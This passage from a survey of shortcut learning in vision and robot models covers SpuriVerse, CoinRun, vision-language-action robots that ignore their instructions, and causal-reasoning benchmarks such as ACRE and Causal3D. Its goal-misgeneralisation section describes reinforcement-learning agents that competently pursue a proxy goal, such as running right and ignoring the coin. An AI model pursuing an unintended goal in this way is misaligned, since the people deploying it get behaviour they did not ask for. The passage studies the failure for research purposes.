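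The other models scored 25% to 35%. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's could reach 40.7% by guessing, so these models tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. A shared shortcut would cause this, but so would ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which are both more common among questions that a strong model gets wrong. The human check should have removed many of the flawed questions.

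Chance also affects step 5. With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point difference is three pictures. Suppose the misleading feature has no effect and a model gets each picture right with probability 0.7. The model will do at least three pictures better on the set without the feature about 11% of the time, and at least one of three independent models will do so about 30% of the time. Of the 194 questions, 124 (64%) passed, so chance can't explain most of them, but some of the 124 types may have passed by chance.

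The 124 questions are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share is probably higher, because the strict filters must have discarded some genuine cases. SpuriVerse is evidence that capable multimodal models make mistakes of this kind, but not that they make them often. The gap of 40 to 65 points between original and ordinary questions doesn't measure frequency either, because it compares questions chosen for being hard with questions chosen at random.

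*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) has a similar design but weaker checks. It starts from images, many of them from ObjectNet, for which CLIP ranks the right category below its top few guesses but not far below. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, then identifies core and spurious features, which become the options in 2,400 questions covering nine kinds of bias. Many open multimodal models use CLIP to process images, so choosing images that CLIP gets wrong puts those models at a particular disadvantage. Unlike SpuriVerse, the benchmark also doesn't compare pictures with and without the suspected feature, so it can't confirm that the feature caused the mistake.

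The newest models in the SpuriVerse comparison, o3 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. Laboratories have released several generations of models since then, and the scores don't measure how those perform.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

Yang and colleagues first tried changing the instructions. Asking a model to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0% but did not help the other two models. GPT-4o's gain may mean little, because the questions were selected for its usual answers being wrong, so almost any change in its answers would help. Warning models about spurious features and asking them to list these before answering worked better. GPT-4o rose to 41.9%, Llama-3.2-11B from 35.5% to 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.9% to 51.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary questions. The models had evidently picked up some of the relevant information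 but given it too little weight, much like the networks trained on Waterbirds.

They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They used 80% of the 124 types for this and tested on the rest:

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen types: Qwen | Unseen types: Llama | Ordinary questions: Qwen | Ordinary questions: Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.2% | 41.6% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
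| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 48.8% | 79.8% | 71.2% |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 45.6% | 59.2% | 81.4% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures | 78.4% | 80.0% | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 71.2% | 74.5% | 64.7% |

Training on generated pictures raised Qwen's score on correlations it had not trained on by 43 points, more than doubling it. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn a general skill of ignoring distractions. The test covers only about 25 original questions, and the "unseen" types can be similar to those used in training, since most of SpuriVerse falls into two broad categories. But the gain is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

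The models may merely have learned to distrust the obvious answer, which is always wrong in SpuriVerse, but Qwen does not reject it every time. If every question had two options and Qwen always switched to the one it would previously have rejected, it would score 64.8% on the unseen types and 18.8% on ordinary questions. More options would lower both scores. Qwen actually scored 78.4% and 67.2%, so it must distinguish between cases to some extent.

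The loss of 14 points on ordinary questions suggests that it does not distinguish them very well. Qwen lost less than 2 points when it was fine-tuned on ordinary questions, so further training alone does not explain the loss. Yang and colleagues infer that models rely on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to discount whatever is most prominent in a picture, which works for many SpuriVerse questions but fails on ordinary questions where the prominent object is the answer. The artificial look of the training pictures may also have contributed.

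A model that had learned which features determine the answer should not get worse at ordinary questions. SpuriVerse rewards ignoring the umbrella but includes no cases where the umbrella is a good clue. Testing the fine-tuned models on images of people with umbrellas in the rain would help show whether they have learned which features determine the answer or have only learned to ignore umbrellas. If they have only learned to ignore umbrellas, they would do worse on these images than before fine-tuning.

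## Agents and robots that act on a visual shortcut

The models described so far return a label or an answer, so a shortcut leads to a wrong output. An agent, a program that chooses one action after another, can avoid every obstacle and still end up in the wrong place, because the cue it uses to choose a destination is separate from its skill at getting there.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but behaves as if the reward were for something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. "Goal" here describes only the agent's behaviour, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

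An agent that competently follows a shortcut can do worse than one that gets stuck. Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside a bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually brings little or no penalty in this game.

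### CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The agent sees the screen and learns through reward-guided trial and error, called reinforcement learning. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level, so the benchmark contained a shortcut from the start. A computer can generate any number of different levels, but this does not remove the shortcut if the coin never moves.

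Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still reached the end of the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. The random program often succeeded because the coin often lies on the route. With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference of 3.63 points, but the difference doesn't show that the trained agent was aiming for the coin, because that agent is also better at staying alive.

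A fairer comparison uses the same agent with the coin made invisible. Shah and colleagues found that hiding the coin barely changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from it, so seeing the coin may have had a small effect.

They also made the wall at the end permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

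In another experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. At test, it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. As with cue conflict in classifiers, there is no right answer, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

### Moving the coin during training

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation reduced them further. Shah and colleagues instead trained their agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and it could then handle coins placed anywhere.

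It is surprising that exceptions in only 2% of levels had this effect, since 5% were not enough in Waterbirds. One possible reason is that the training set was larger. Its 2,000 exceptions, out of 100,000 levels, are harder to memorise than the 240 in Waterbirds.

A little variation in the training data is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they instead varied its position within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The researchers expect agents to learn such a substitute when it is easier to learn than the intended target, an idea close to simplicity bias.

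Armstrong and colleagues kept the training levels unchanged and let the agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm then produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and a person could pick the right one. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They present this as solving the CoinRun problem, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

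### Robots that can do without their instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by converting camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into movements. Developers usually take a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The robot's actions are supposed to depend on the instruction, but in many recordings the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

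A model can do well on ordinary tests even if it ignores its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the instructions given to trained models in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. It fell to 10.2% on the part of LIBERO where all tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

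Fang and colleagues tested whether robots that can manage without instructions still follow them when given, by asking for other feasible tasks in the same scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original training task in 60.9%. When they removed the object used in the original task from one group of scenes, the average success rate of three models rose from 20% to 40%. Removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, which could explain some of the gain, but the 60.9% figure shows that repeating the original task was a large part of π0.5's problem.

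Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to the way researchers assemble robot data. Large datasets combine many small collections, each with few camera positions and few tasks, and the collections barely overlap. Suppose that two collections of equal size share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each. Xing and colleagues show that the strength of the link between viewpoint and task is then

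4 / (C + 4),

where 0 means no link and 1 means that each determines the other. C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits.

If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link is 1/3. Even then, knowing the viewpoint narrows the eight tasks to four, much as knowing the background narrows the options in the many-to-many version of Spawrious. More variety within each collection makes it harder to identify the task from the viewpoint alone, but the viewpoint still gives just as much information about the task unless the collections overlap.

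### Crossing the instruction and the cue

Xing and colleagues also showed the problem on a physical robot. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) used this crossed design to compare several models in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained each model on two tasks, each paired with an irrelevant visual cue, and then swapped the cues. They report a success rate and a shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with that cue in training. No trial can count as both, so the remaining trials are other kinds of failure.

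They ran the test in three settings:

- In the LIBERO simulator, the robot picks up one of two bowls, and the cue is the camera's viewpoint.
- In RoboTwin, another simulator, a two-armed robot puts a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the cue is a brown or white background.
- On a physical two-armed robot, the task is to put a cup on the left or right target. The cue is the cup's colour, and in a second version there is also a blue towel in the background of the left-hand task.

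The proposed remedy, task scrubbing, trains an extra classifier to identify the task from the model's representation of the image, while training the part of the model that processes images to make this harder. This keeps changing how the cue is represented, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. The cue remains in the image and also in the representation, since a new linear classifier could still identify the task from the representation after training.

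The table shows results without and with scrubbing. SmolVLA is a small open model, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design built on an older vision-language network. "Neither" is the remainder after subtracting successes and shortcuts.

| Setting and cue | Model | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Neither | Success, familiar pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, viewpoint | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 90% → 27% | 62% → 74% |
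| Simulated, viewpoint | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 1% → 52% | 70% → 69% |
| Simulated, viewpoint | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 0% → 44% | 66% → 45% |
| Simulated, background | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 38% | 94% → 85% |
| Simulated, background | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 0% → 22% | 97% → 57% |
| Physical, cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% | 22.5% → 2.5% | 95% → 95% |
| Physical, colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 25% → 7.5% | 100% → 97.5% |
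| Physical, colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

The first two rows show that the shortcut rate can distinguish failures that look alike in the success rate. Swapping the viewpoints cut SmolVLA's success from 62% to 10% and π0's from 70% to 0%. π0 went for the wrong bowl in almost every trial. SmolVLA never did, but it usually failed to finish the task, perhaps because it had never seen that task from that angle.

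After scrubbing, π0 no longer follows the viewpoint at all, but it still fails in 52% of crossed trials.

Intermediate shortcut rates are harder to interpret than rates near 100%, because a robot that picked between the two tasks at random would attempt the cue's task about half the time. For rates like 28% or 45%, it would help to know how often the robot attempts the wrong task when the cue and the instruction agree.

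The models in each setting learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain their differences. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network with the older one was enough to raise the shortcut rate on the background test from 0% to 100%. Gerigk and colleagues found that a network's scores on general benchmarks did not predict how prone the robot was to shortcuts.

On the viewpoint test, scrubbing worked for only two of three training runs of π0.5, and the third still mostly followed the cue. The strength of the extra training signal ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by success on crossed trials, which raises the same difficulty as choosing IRM's settings on coloured digits. The physical experiments used one training run per condition and 20 trials per combination, and did not include π0 or π0.5.

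### Masks over the irrelevant parts of the view

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for reducing shortcut learning without knowing the misleading cue in advance. A small network is trained to mark the parts of an image that matter for a task, such as the robot and the objects it handles. During fine-tuning, an extra loss trains the robot model to put more of its attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the image) on the marked regions. These marked regions are used only during training, and the finished model receives the whole scene.

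The robots were tested with irrelevant objects added to the scene. Averaged over eight simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 41% to 71% in cluttered scenes and from 83% to 88% in familiar ones. The other three models also improved. On a physical arm, averaged over five tasks with 30 trials each, π0.5's success rate rose from 27% to 53% with distractions and from 60% to 69% without.

These tests don't set the suspected shortcut against the correct cue, so the success rate doesn't show why a robot fails among unfamiliar objects. It may be following one of them, or the clutter may be disrupting its movements. Sun and colleagues also report that attention overlapped far better with human-drawn masks after training, but the extra loss directly rewards that overlap. Attention is also an unreliable guide to what controls a robot. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image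 instead of scrubbing, π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%.

Masking can't remove a cue that belongs to a relevant object. In the physical test, for example, any sensible mask would include the cup and therefore its colour. Masking also can't stop a change of viewpoint from altering the marked regions. Sun and colleagues add that the masks depend on human labels and may fail when the relevant objects are hidden, ambiguous or unlike those in the labelled data.

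Another option is to change the data, as with the CoinRun levels. *CAST* (2025) adds labels for actions the robot could have taken instead, which doubled the success rate on manipulation tasks when distracting objects were present.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

A robot can pass a crossed test without looking for the object it is told to use. In RoboTwin, the blue mat is always on the left and the red mat is always on the right, so a robot that has memorised one movement for each instruction would succeed with any background.

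Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested for a visual shortcut by swapping the requested object with another one in five simulated LIBERO tasks and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

In the next test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object in it. SmolVLA and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0 mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they did respond to the instruction, but used it to recall a location. SmolVLA's result also shows that a model with a shortcut rate of zero for one cue, such as viewpoint, can still rely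 on another.

An object's name affects π0.5's movement by two routes, directly and by helping the model find the object in the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model could therefore locate the object to some extent, but it usually went to the remembered location instead. With the objects in their original places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route, because both routes then lead to the same place.

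## Finding the causes within a scene: ACRE, Causal Triplet and Causal3D

The earlier experiments test which features of an image change a model's answer. Another group of benchmarks tests whether a system can work out how some things in an image affect others, such as whether a heavier block deforms a spring more. The causes are objects and quantities in the scene, and the outcome is another part of the scene rather than a label or the model's output.

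### ACRE: which objects switch on the machine

Psychologists have long tested children's causal reasoning with a "Blicket detector", a machine that lights up and makes a noise when certain objects, called Blickets, are placed on it. The children watch a few trials and then say which objects are Blickets. *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test for vision models, with 30,000 problems made from rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each problem shows six trials, in which some objects sit on a machine that is either lit or unlit. Four questions follow, each asking whether the machine would be on or off with a given set of objects, or whether the trials don't give enough information to tell.

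The machine lights up whenever at least one Blicket is on it. Two patterns of trials separate causal reasoning from counting how often things occur together:

- A alone works, B alone fails, and A and B together work. B is not a Blicket, even though the machine lit up once while B was on it, because A accounts for that. Psychologists say that A screens off B.
- A and B together work, and A alone works. Nobody has tried B alone, and the machine would have lit up in the first trial with or without it. B therefore remains undetermined, a case known as backward blocking.

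In the second pattern, the machine was on in every trial that included B, so a system that counts co-occurrences will call B a Blicket. Suppose every object starts with a 50% chance of being a Blicket. When A and B together switch on the machine, the chance for B rises to 2/3, because this rules out only the possibility that neither is a Blicket. When A then switches it on alone, the chance for B falls back to 50%.

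ACRE also has two easier types of question. In a direct question, the trials show the object on its own. In an indirect one, A and B together work but A alone fails, so B must be a Blicket. The table gives accuracy on test problems drawn like the training problems:

| System | Direct | Indirect | Screening off | Backward blocking | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-occurrence rule | 88.9% | 99.3% | 7.2% | 1.7% | 46.6% |
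| CNN-BERT | 52.2% | 44.5% | 42.6% | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| MXGNet | 27.7% | 29.6% | 14.9% | 59.1% | 33.0% |
| Independence tests | 84.5% | 29.3% | 78.3% | 20.5% | 59.3% |
| Fitted equations | 91.6% | 69.3% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 66.3% |

CNN-BERT and MXGNet are neural networks that learn the whole task from pictures and correct answers. The other three systems first use a detector to list the objects in each picture, then apply a reasoning method to the list. The co-occurrence rule scores each object by how often it appeared with a lit machine. It fails almost completely on screening off and backward blocking. The rule itself must be the cause, because the two better systems use the same detector.

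Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seven neural networks they tested also tend to follow co-occurrence. The scores above don't fit that description well, since a network that tracked co-occurrence would get about 90% of the direct questions right. The best of the seven, CNN-BERT, answered all four questions correctly in only 3.5% of problems.

The evidence is better on a shifted version of the test, in which the machine lights up in three of the six trials during training and in four at test. A simple convolutional network correctly answered 87.6% of indirect questions, but 11.6% of screening-off questions and 3.6% of backward-blocking questions. But "on" is the right answer to indirect questions and the wrong answer to the other two types, so a network that answered "on" more often when more trials showed the machine lit would produce the same pattern without tracking any particular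 object.

MXGNet's 59.1% on backward blocking probably doesn't show good reasoning either. "Undetermined" is the right answer to all of these questions and no others, so a system that always gave it would score 100% on them. MXGNet did worse than guessing on everything else, which suggests that it gave this answer too often.

The most accurate system fits equations to the six trials and finds the state of the machine that agrees best with them. It got only 12.0% of the backward-blocking questions right, perhaps because a single set of fitted equations can't easily express that two explanations fit equally well. These questions make up 26.8% of the test, so a system could get all of them wrong and score as high as 73.2%.

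Scores stayed about the same when the test used combinations of shape, material and colour that had not appeared in training.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) cites experiments in which children aged three and four could tell within two trials whether an object was a Blicket. It warns against a direct comparison because the set-ups differ. For instance, the networks in ACRE had to learn the machine's rule from the answers to 6,000 training problems.

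Later tests have mostly given ACRE to language models as text. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), GPT models overfitted to the backward-blocking cases when the trials were described in ordinary language, but not when they were written in symbols. The causal problem was the same in both versions, so the wording must have affected the answers. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) found that language models without extra training mostly did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The text versions don't require models to recognise objects, so these results show difficulties with the reasoning itself, but not how a current multimodal model would do on the pictures.

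### Learning what the variables are

The better systems in ACRE depend on a detector trained to name objects. Causal representation learning instead tries to find the relevant variables in the pixels. It aims to turn an image into a few numbers, each representing one thing in the scene that can be changed separately, and to learn how these things affect one another.

Single images are not enough to determine which numbers a network should use to represent a scene. Suppose each picture shows a lamp at height a and a ball at position b. A network could store a and b, or it could store a + b and a − b. Either pair is enough to redraw the picture, so training a network only to compress and redraw images does not favor the first pair.

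Pairs of images taken before and after an action can help distinguish the two encodings. If someone raises the lamp from 3 to 5 and leaves the ball at 1, only one number changes in the first encoding, from (3, 1) to (5, 1), while both change in the second, from (4, 2) to (6, 4). Many methods therefore look for a representation in which an action changes as little as possible. This works if the action left the rest of the scene unchanged, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in a kitchen where the camera also moves.

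### Causal Triplet: naming the action

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested these ideas on more realistic images. A network is given images of a scene before and after an action and has to name the action: opening, closing, switching on, switching off, cleaning, dirtying or breaking. The dataset has 100,000 image pairs from simulated homes, with 24 kinds of object, and 2,632 pairs from real videos of people in kitchens.

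The object offers a shortcut, because in training some actions occur only with some objects. Liu, Alahi and colleagues built two tests to break it. One uses familiar objects, but pairs each with actions that it never underwent in training. The other uses kinds of object that did not appear in training at all. They began with simulated images of one object at a time and trained an 18-layer ResNet in three ways, all of which reached 94% to 96% in distribution:

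| Training | New combinations | New kinds of object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36% | 48% |
| Object's identity discouraged in the action representation | 41% | 50% |
| Sparse changes encouraged in the image representation | 47% | 54% |

A network that chose the action from the object alone would score 0% on new combinations, because they pair every object with actions it never had in training. Guessing at random among the seven actions would score about 14%. The ordinary network scored 36%, which suggests that it made some use of the visible change, but far too little.

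Liu, Alahi and colleagues then froze the ordinary network and trained a second classifier on the vector from which the network predicts the action. This classifier identified the object correctly 87% of the time, which they take as a sign that the network relies heavily on the object. The drop from 96% to 36% is stronger evidence of that reliance, because a network can encode a feature that has little influence on its predictions, as the Waterbirds experiments showed.

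Both remedies need extra information. The first requires someone to suspect the object's identity and label it. The second requires a record of which parts of the scene each action should affect. The gains are also uncertain, because scores on new combinations had a spread of 13 to 18 points around each average over ten runs. A five-point gain could easily be chance, and the evidence for the eleven-point gain is only moderate.

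### What object-based representations gained

Scenes with many objects are harder, because the network also has to find the one that changed. An object-based representation gives each object its own vector, so that a program can match the objects in the two pictures and look for differences. Liu, Alahi and colleagues compared such representations with ordinary ones, using new kinds of object for the shifted test:

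| Images | Representation | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | ResNet | 83% | 30% |
| Simulated | Exact mask of the changed object | 90% | 42% |
| Simulated | Slot Attention, regions averaged | 49% | 15% |
| Simulated | Slot Attention, regions matched | 66% | 21% |
| Real kitchens | ResNet | 42% | 17% |
| Real kitchens | CLIP | 45% | 24% |
| Real kitchens | GroupViT, regions averaged | 47% | 24% |
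| Real kitchens | GroupViT, regions matched | 52% | 27% |

The second row shows how much a nearly perfect division into objects could help. The simulator supplied the outline of the object that had changed, and the network weakened its signals from everywhere else. Accuracy on new kinds of object rose from 30% to 42%. The network was still wrong more than half the time, so finding the right object is only part of the problem.

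Slot Attention learns to divide pictures into regions without labels. Matching the regions between the two pictures worked better than averaging them, but neither version did as well as the ordinary ResNet. That comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the ResNet on the task and kept the Slot Attention network frozen. Slot Attention's blurry reconstructions also suggest it had not divided the scenes very well.

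In images of real kitchens, GroupViT scored ten points higher than the ResNet on new kinds of object. GroupViT is pretrained on web images and groups patches into regions. Most of the gain seems to come from pretraining, because CLIP and the averaged version of GroupViT reached 24% without using separate objects at this stage. Matching the regions added three points, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

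The benchmark is limited as a test of causal variables because every object state in the simulated data is binary, such as open or closed, and there are too few real pairs to train a representation from scratch.

### Causal3D: scenes with known equations

*CAUSAL 3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) builds scenes from continuous variables, with the full causal graph known in advance. It has 19 datasets, each with 10,000 samples and two to five variables. Eight datasets follow real physics: a spring, a seesaw, a pendulum, water flow, a parabola, a reflection, a convex lens and a magnet. The other eleven show balls, cubes, cuboids and cones whose sizes follow invented rules, such as a cube having 1.5 times the volume of a ball.

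To make a sample, the researchers draw values for the variables that have no causes in the scene, calculate the others from the equations, and render the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each sample is available as a row in a table and as images from several camera positions. Many of the physical scenes come with a choice of plain or realistic backgrounds.

The benchmark has three tasks:

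1. Recover the causal graph from the table, without any images.
2. Learn a representation from images in which changing one variable also changes its effects.
3. Work out the causal graph from a few images, and predict what happens when one variable changes.

### What observation alone can reveal

The first task, causal discovery, raises the question of when data collected without any intervention can reveal which way the arrows run. When they can, the graph is said to be identifiable. In the spring scene, a block of weight W deforms a spring of stiffness k by X = W/k. The researchers choose W and k independently. Suppose that each can be 1 or 2, with equal probability:

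| W | k | X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Over all four rows, knowing W doesn't help predict k. Among the rows where X is 1, however, W and k are always equal. Fixing X, their common effect, makes the two causes related.

This pattern identifies the direction of the arrows. If W affected X and X affected k, then W and k would normally be related overall and unrelated once X was fixed. The same would be true if k affected X and X affected W, or if X affected both. Only arrows from W and k into X give the pattern in the table, so a program could find the direction of causation without intervening on the spring. The argument assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the three, and that no effects cancel exactly and hide a relationship.

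Two variables on their own give no such pattern. In the reflection scene, the incoming light A determines the outgoing light B. But the probabilities in any table of A and B can be written in two ways,

P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B),

so the same table fits an arrow in either direction. Choosing between them takes a further assumption.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues add noise to provide a clue to the arrow's direction. Their equation is B = A + ε, where ε is random, independent of A, and spread evenly over some range. Suppose A lies between 0 and 10 and ε between −1 and 1. For any value of A, the possible values of B cover a range of 2. But the range of possible values of A depends on B. If B is 5, A can be anywhere from 4 to 6, but if B is 11, A must be 10. Noise of constant spread therefore fits an arrow from A to B but not the reverse. If A and ε both followed bell curves, the spread would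 be constant in both directions and the clue would disappear.

### Results from tables and learned representations

Liu, Qiao and colleagues gave the tables to seven standard discovery methods and to Causal Copilot, a language-model agent. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that were found. If a method found both arrows in the spring graph but added a false one from W to k, these shares would be 2/3 and 1, and F1 would be 0.8.

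F1 generally fell as the number of variables rose from two to five, in both physical and hypothetical scenes. Part of this fall would happen without any loss of skill, because larger graphs have more possible arrows to get wrong. A program that drew every possible arrow in both directions would score 0.67 on the reflection scene, where one of the two possible arrows is real. It would score 0.50 on the spring, with two real arrows out of six, and 0.46 on the pendulum, with six out of twenty. Comparing each method with this baseline would better show how much harder the larger graphs are.

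For the second task, the researchers trained four networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then redraw it. After training, they changed one of the numbers and looked at the new picture. Reducing the weight of the block also reduced the spring's deformation, but changing the deformation directly did not change the weight. A causal representation should behave this way, because changing an effect should not change its causes.

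The result is less impressive because many of these methods are given all or part of the causal graph, and some are also given labels for the variables. If a network is given the arrow from weight to deformation, a one-way effect doesn't show that it discovered the direction from images. Liu, Qiao and colleagues recognise that this makes the usual scores for causal discovery unfair, so they judged the networks from example pictures, which showed distortions and properties that had not been fully separated. Such examples can show that a method sometimes works, but not how often.

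### Known physics as a shortcut

In the third task, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude received a few images and a list of the variables, and had to fill in a grid showing which variables affect which. They did much better on physical scenes than on hypothetical ones, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues attribute to physical knowledge the models had learned from text. The models' scores on physical scenes fell as the number of variables grew.

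The prompt makes this explanation very plausible. A model given the names "weight", "spring constant" and "deformation" can produce the graph without using the images. Prior knowledge then serves as a shortcut, because the names usually go with the right answer in familiar physics but don't help when the rule is new. One version of the prompt reveals even more, because the first of its three worked examples is the spring, with its completed grid.

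This shortcut is also to be expected because a few images often can't reveal the graph to anyone. With five samples, two unrelated variables that follow bell curves will show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. Even a careful observer couldn't tell from five images whether W and k were independent, the fact that identifies the spring's graph. The poor scores on hypothetical scenes may therefore be due as much to insufficient evidence as to the models' lack of skill.

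The pictures had some effect on scores, which changed with the camera position and fell with realistic backgrounds even though the variable names stayed the same. Showing several views at once tended to lower scores on the spring and raise them on the parabola with a plain background. But picking the best and worst of nine views will exaggerate the differences between them, and a distracting background can lower a score even if the model never extracts the relevant quantities.

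The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about what would happen if one variable changed:

| Model | Reflection | Lens | Magnetic field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 96.7% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 96.7% | 13.3% |

All nine scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 answers. Even 30 random guesses would have included some right answers, so Gemini must have consistently chosen a wrong option to score 0%.

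Liu, Qiao and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on prior knowledge and largely ignored the visual evidence. The magnet is also the hardest of the three cases. The direction of the field at the needle depends on the magnet's rotation and both of the needle's coordinates, through a complicated formula. A model might use the images and still get the calculation wrong. Asking the same questions without the images would help separate these explanations. If the answers stayed the same, the images were not contributing.

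A stronger test would use images that contradict what the names suggest, such as springs that deform less under heavier blocks. This would put the names and the images in conflict, as the cat with elephant skin did for shape and texture. The hypothetical scenes only remove the cue from the names, because they use shapes whose behavior a model can't predict from its training.

All three models date from 2024 and were tested in the versions available in January 2025, so their scores are not evidence of how well current models handle tasks involving a magnet.

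### Newer models and newer tests

*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) found a similar gap between identifying a causal graph and identifying a change from pictures. It used three simulated systems with four variables each: a pendulum with a lamp and a shadow, a leaking glass of water, and a robot arm that operates coloured lights. In one task, models were tested on whether they could identify, for every ordered pair of variables, if the first directly causes the second to change. In another, they were given the causal graph and two pictures, and had to identify the variable that someone had changed rather than those that changed as a result.

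The table shows accuracy without worked examples. The baseline for "no" follows from the number of arrows in each graph.

| Task and model | Pendulum | Water | Lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the arrows: always "no" (calculated) | 66.7% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Naming the arrows: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Naming the arrows: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 91.6% | 73.2% |
| Finding the changed variable: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.3% | 48.4% | 32.1% |
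| Finding the changed variable: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 37.6% | 10.5% |

Both models correctly identified every causal arrow in the pendulum scene, but they identified which variable had changed between two pictures less than half the time. The second task is a better test of whether a model uses the images, because general knowledge is enough to answer that a lamp's position affects a shadow, but not to tell what changed between two particular pictures. Several models mostly answered that the lamp's position had changed, perhaps because the lamp is the most noticeable object.

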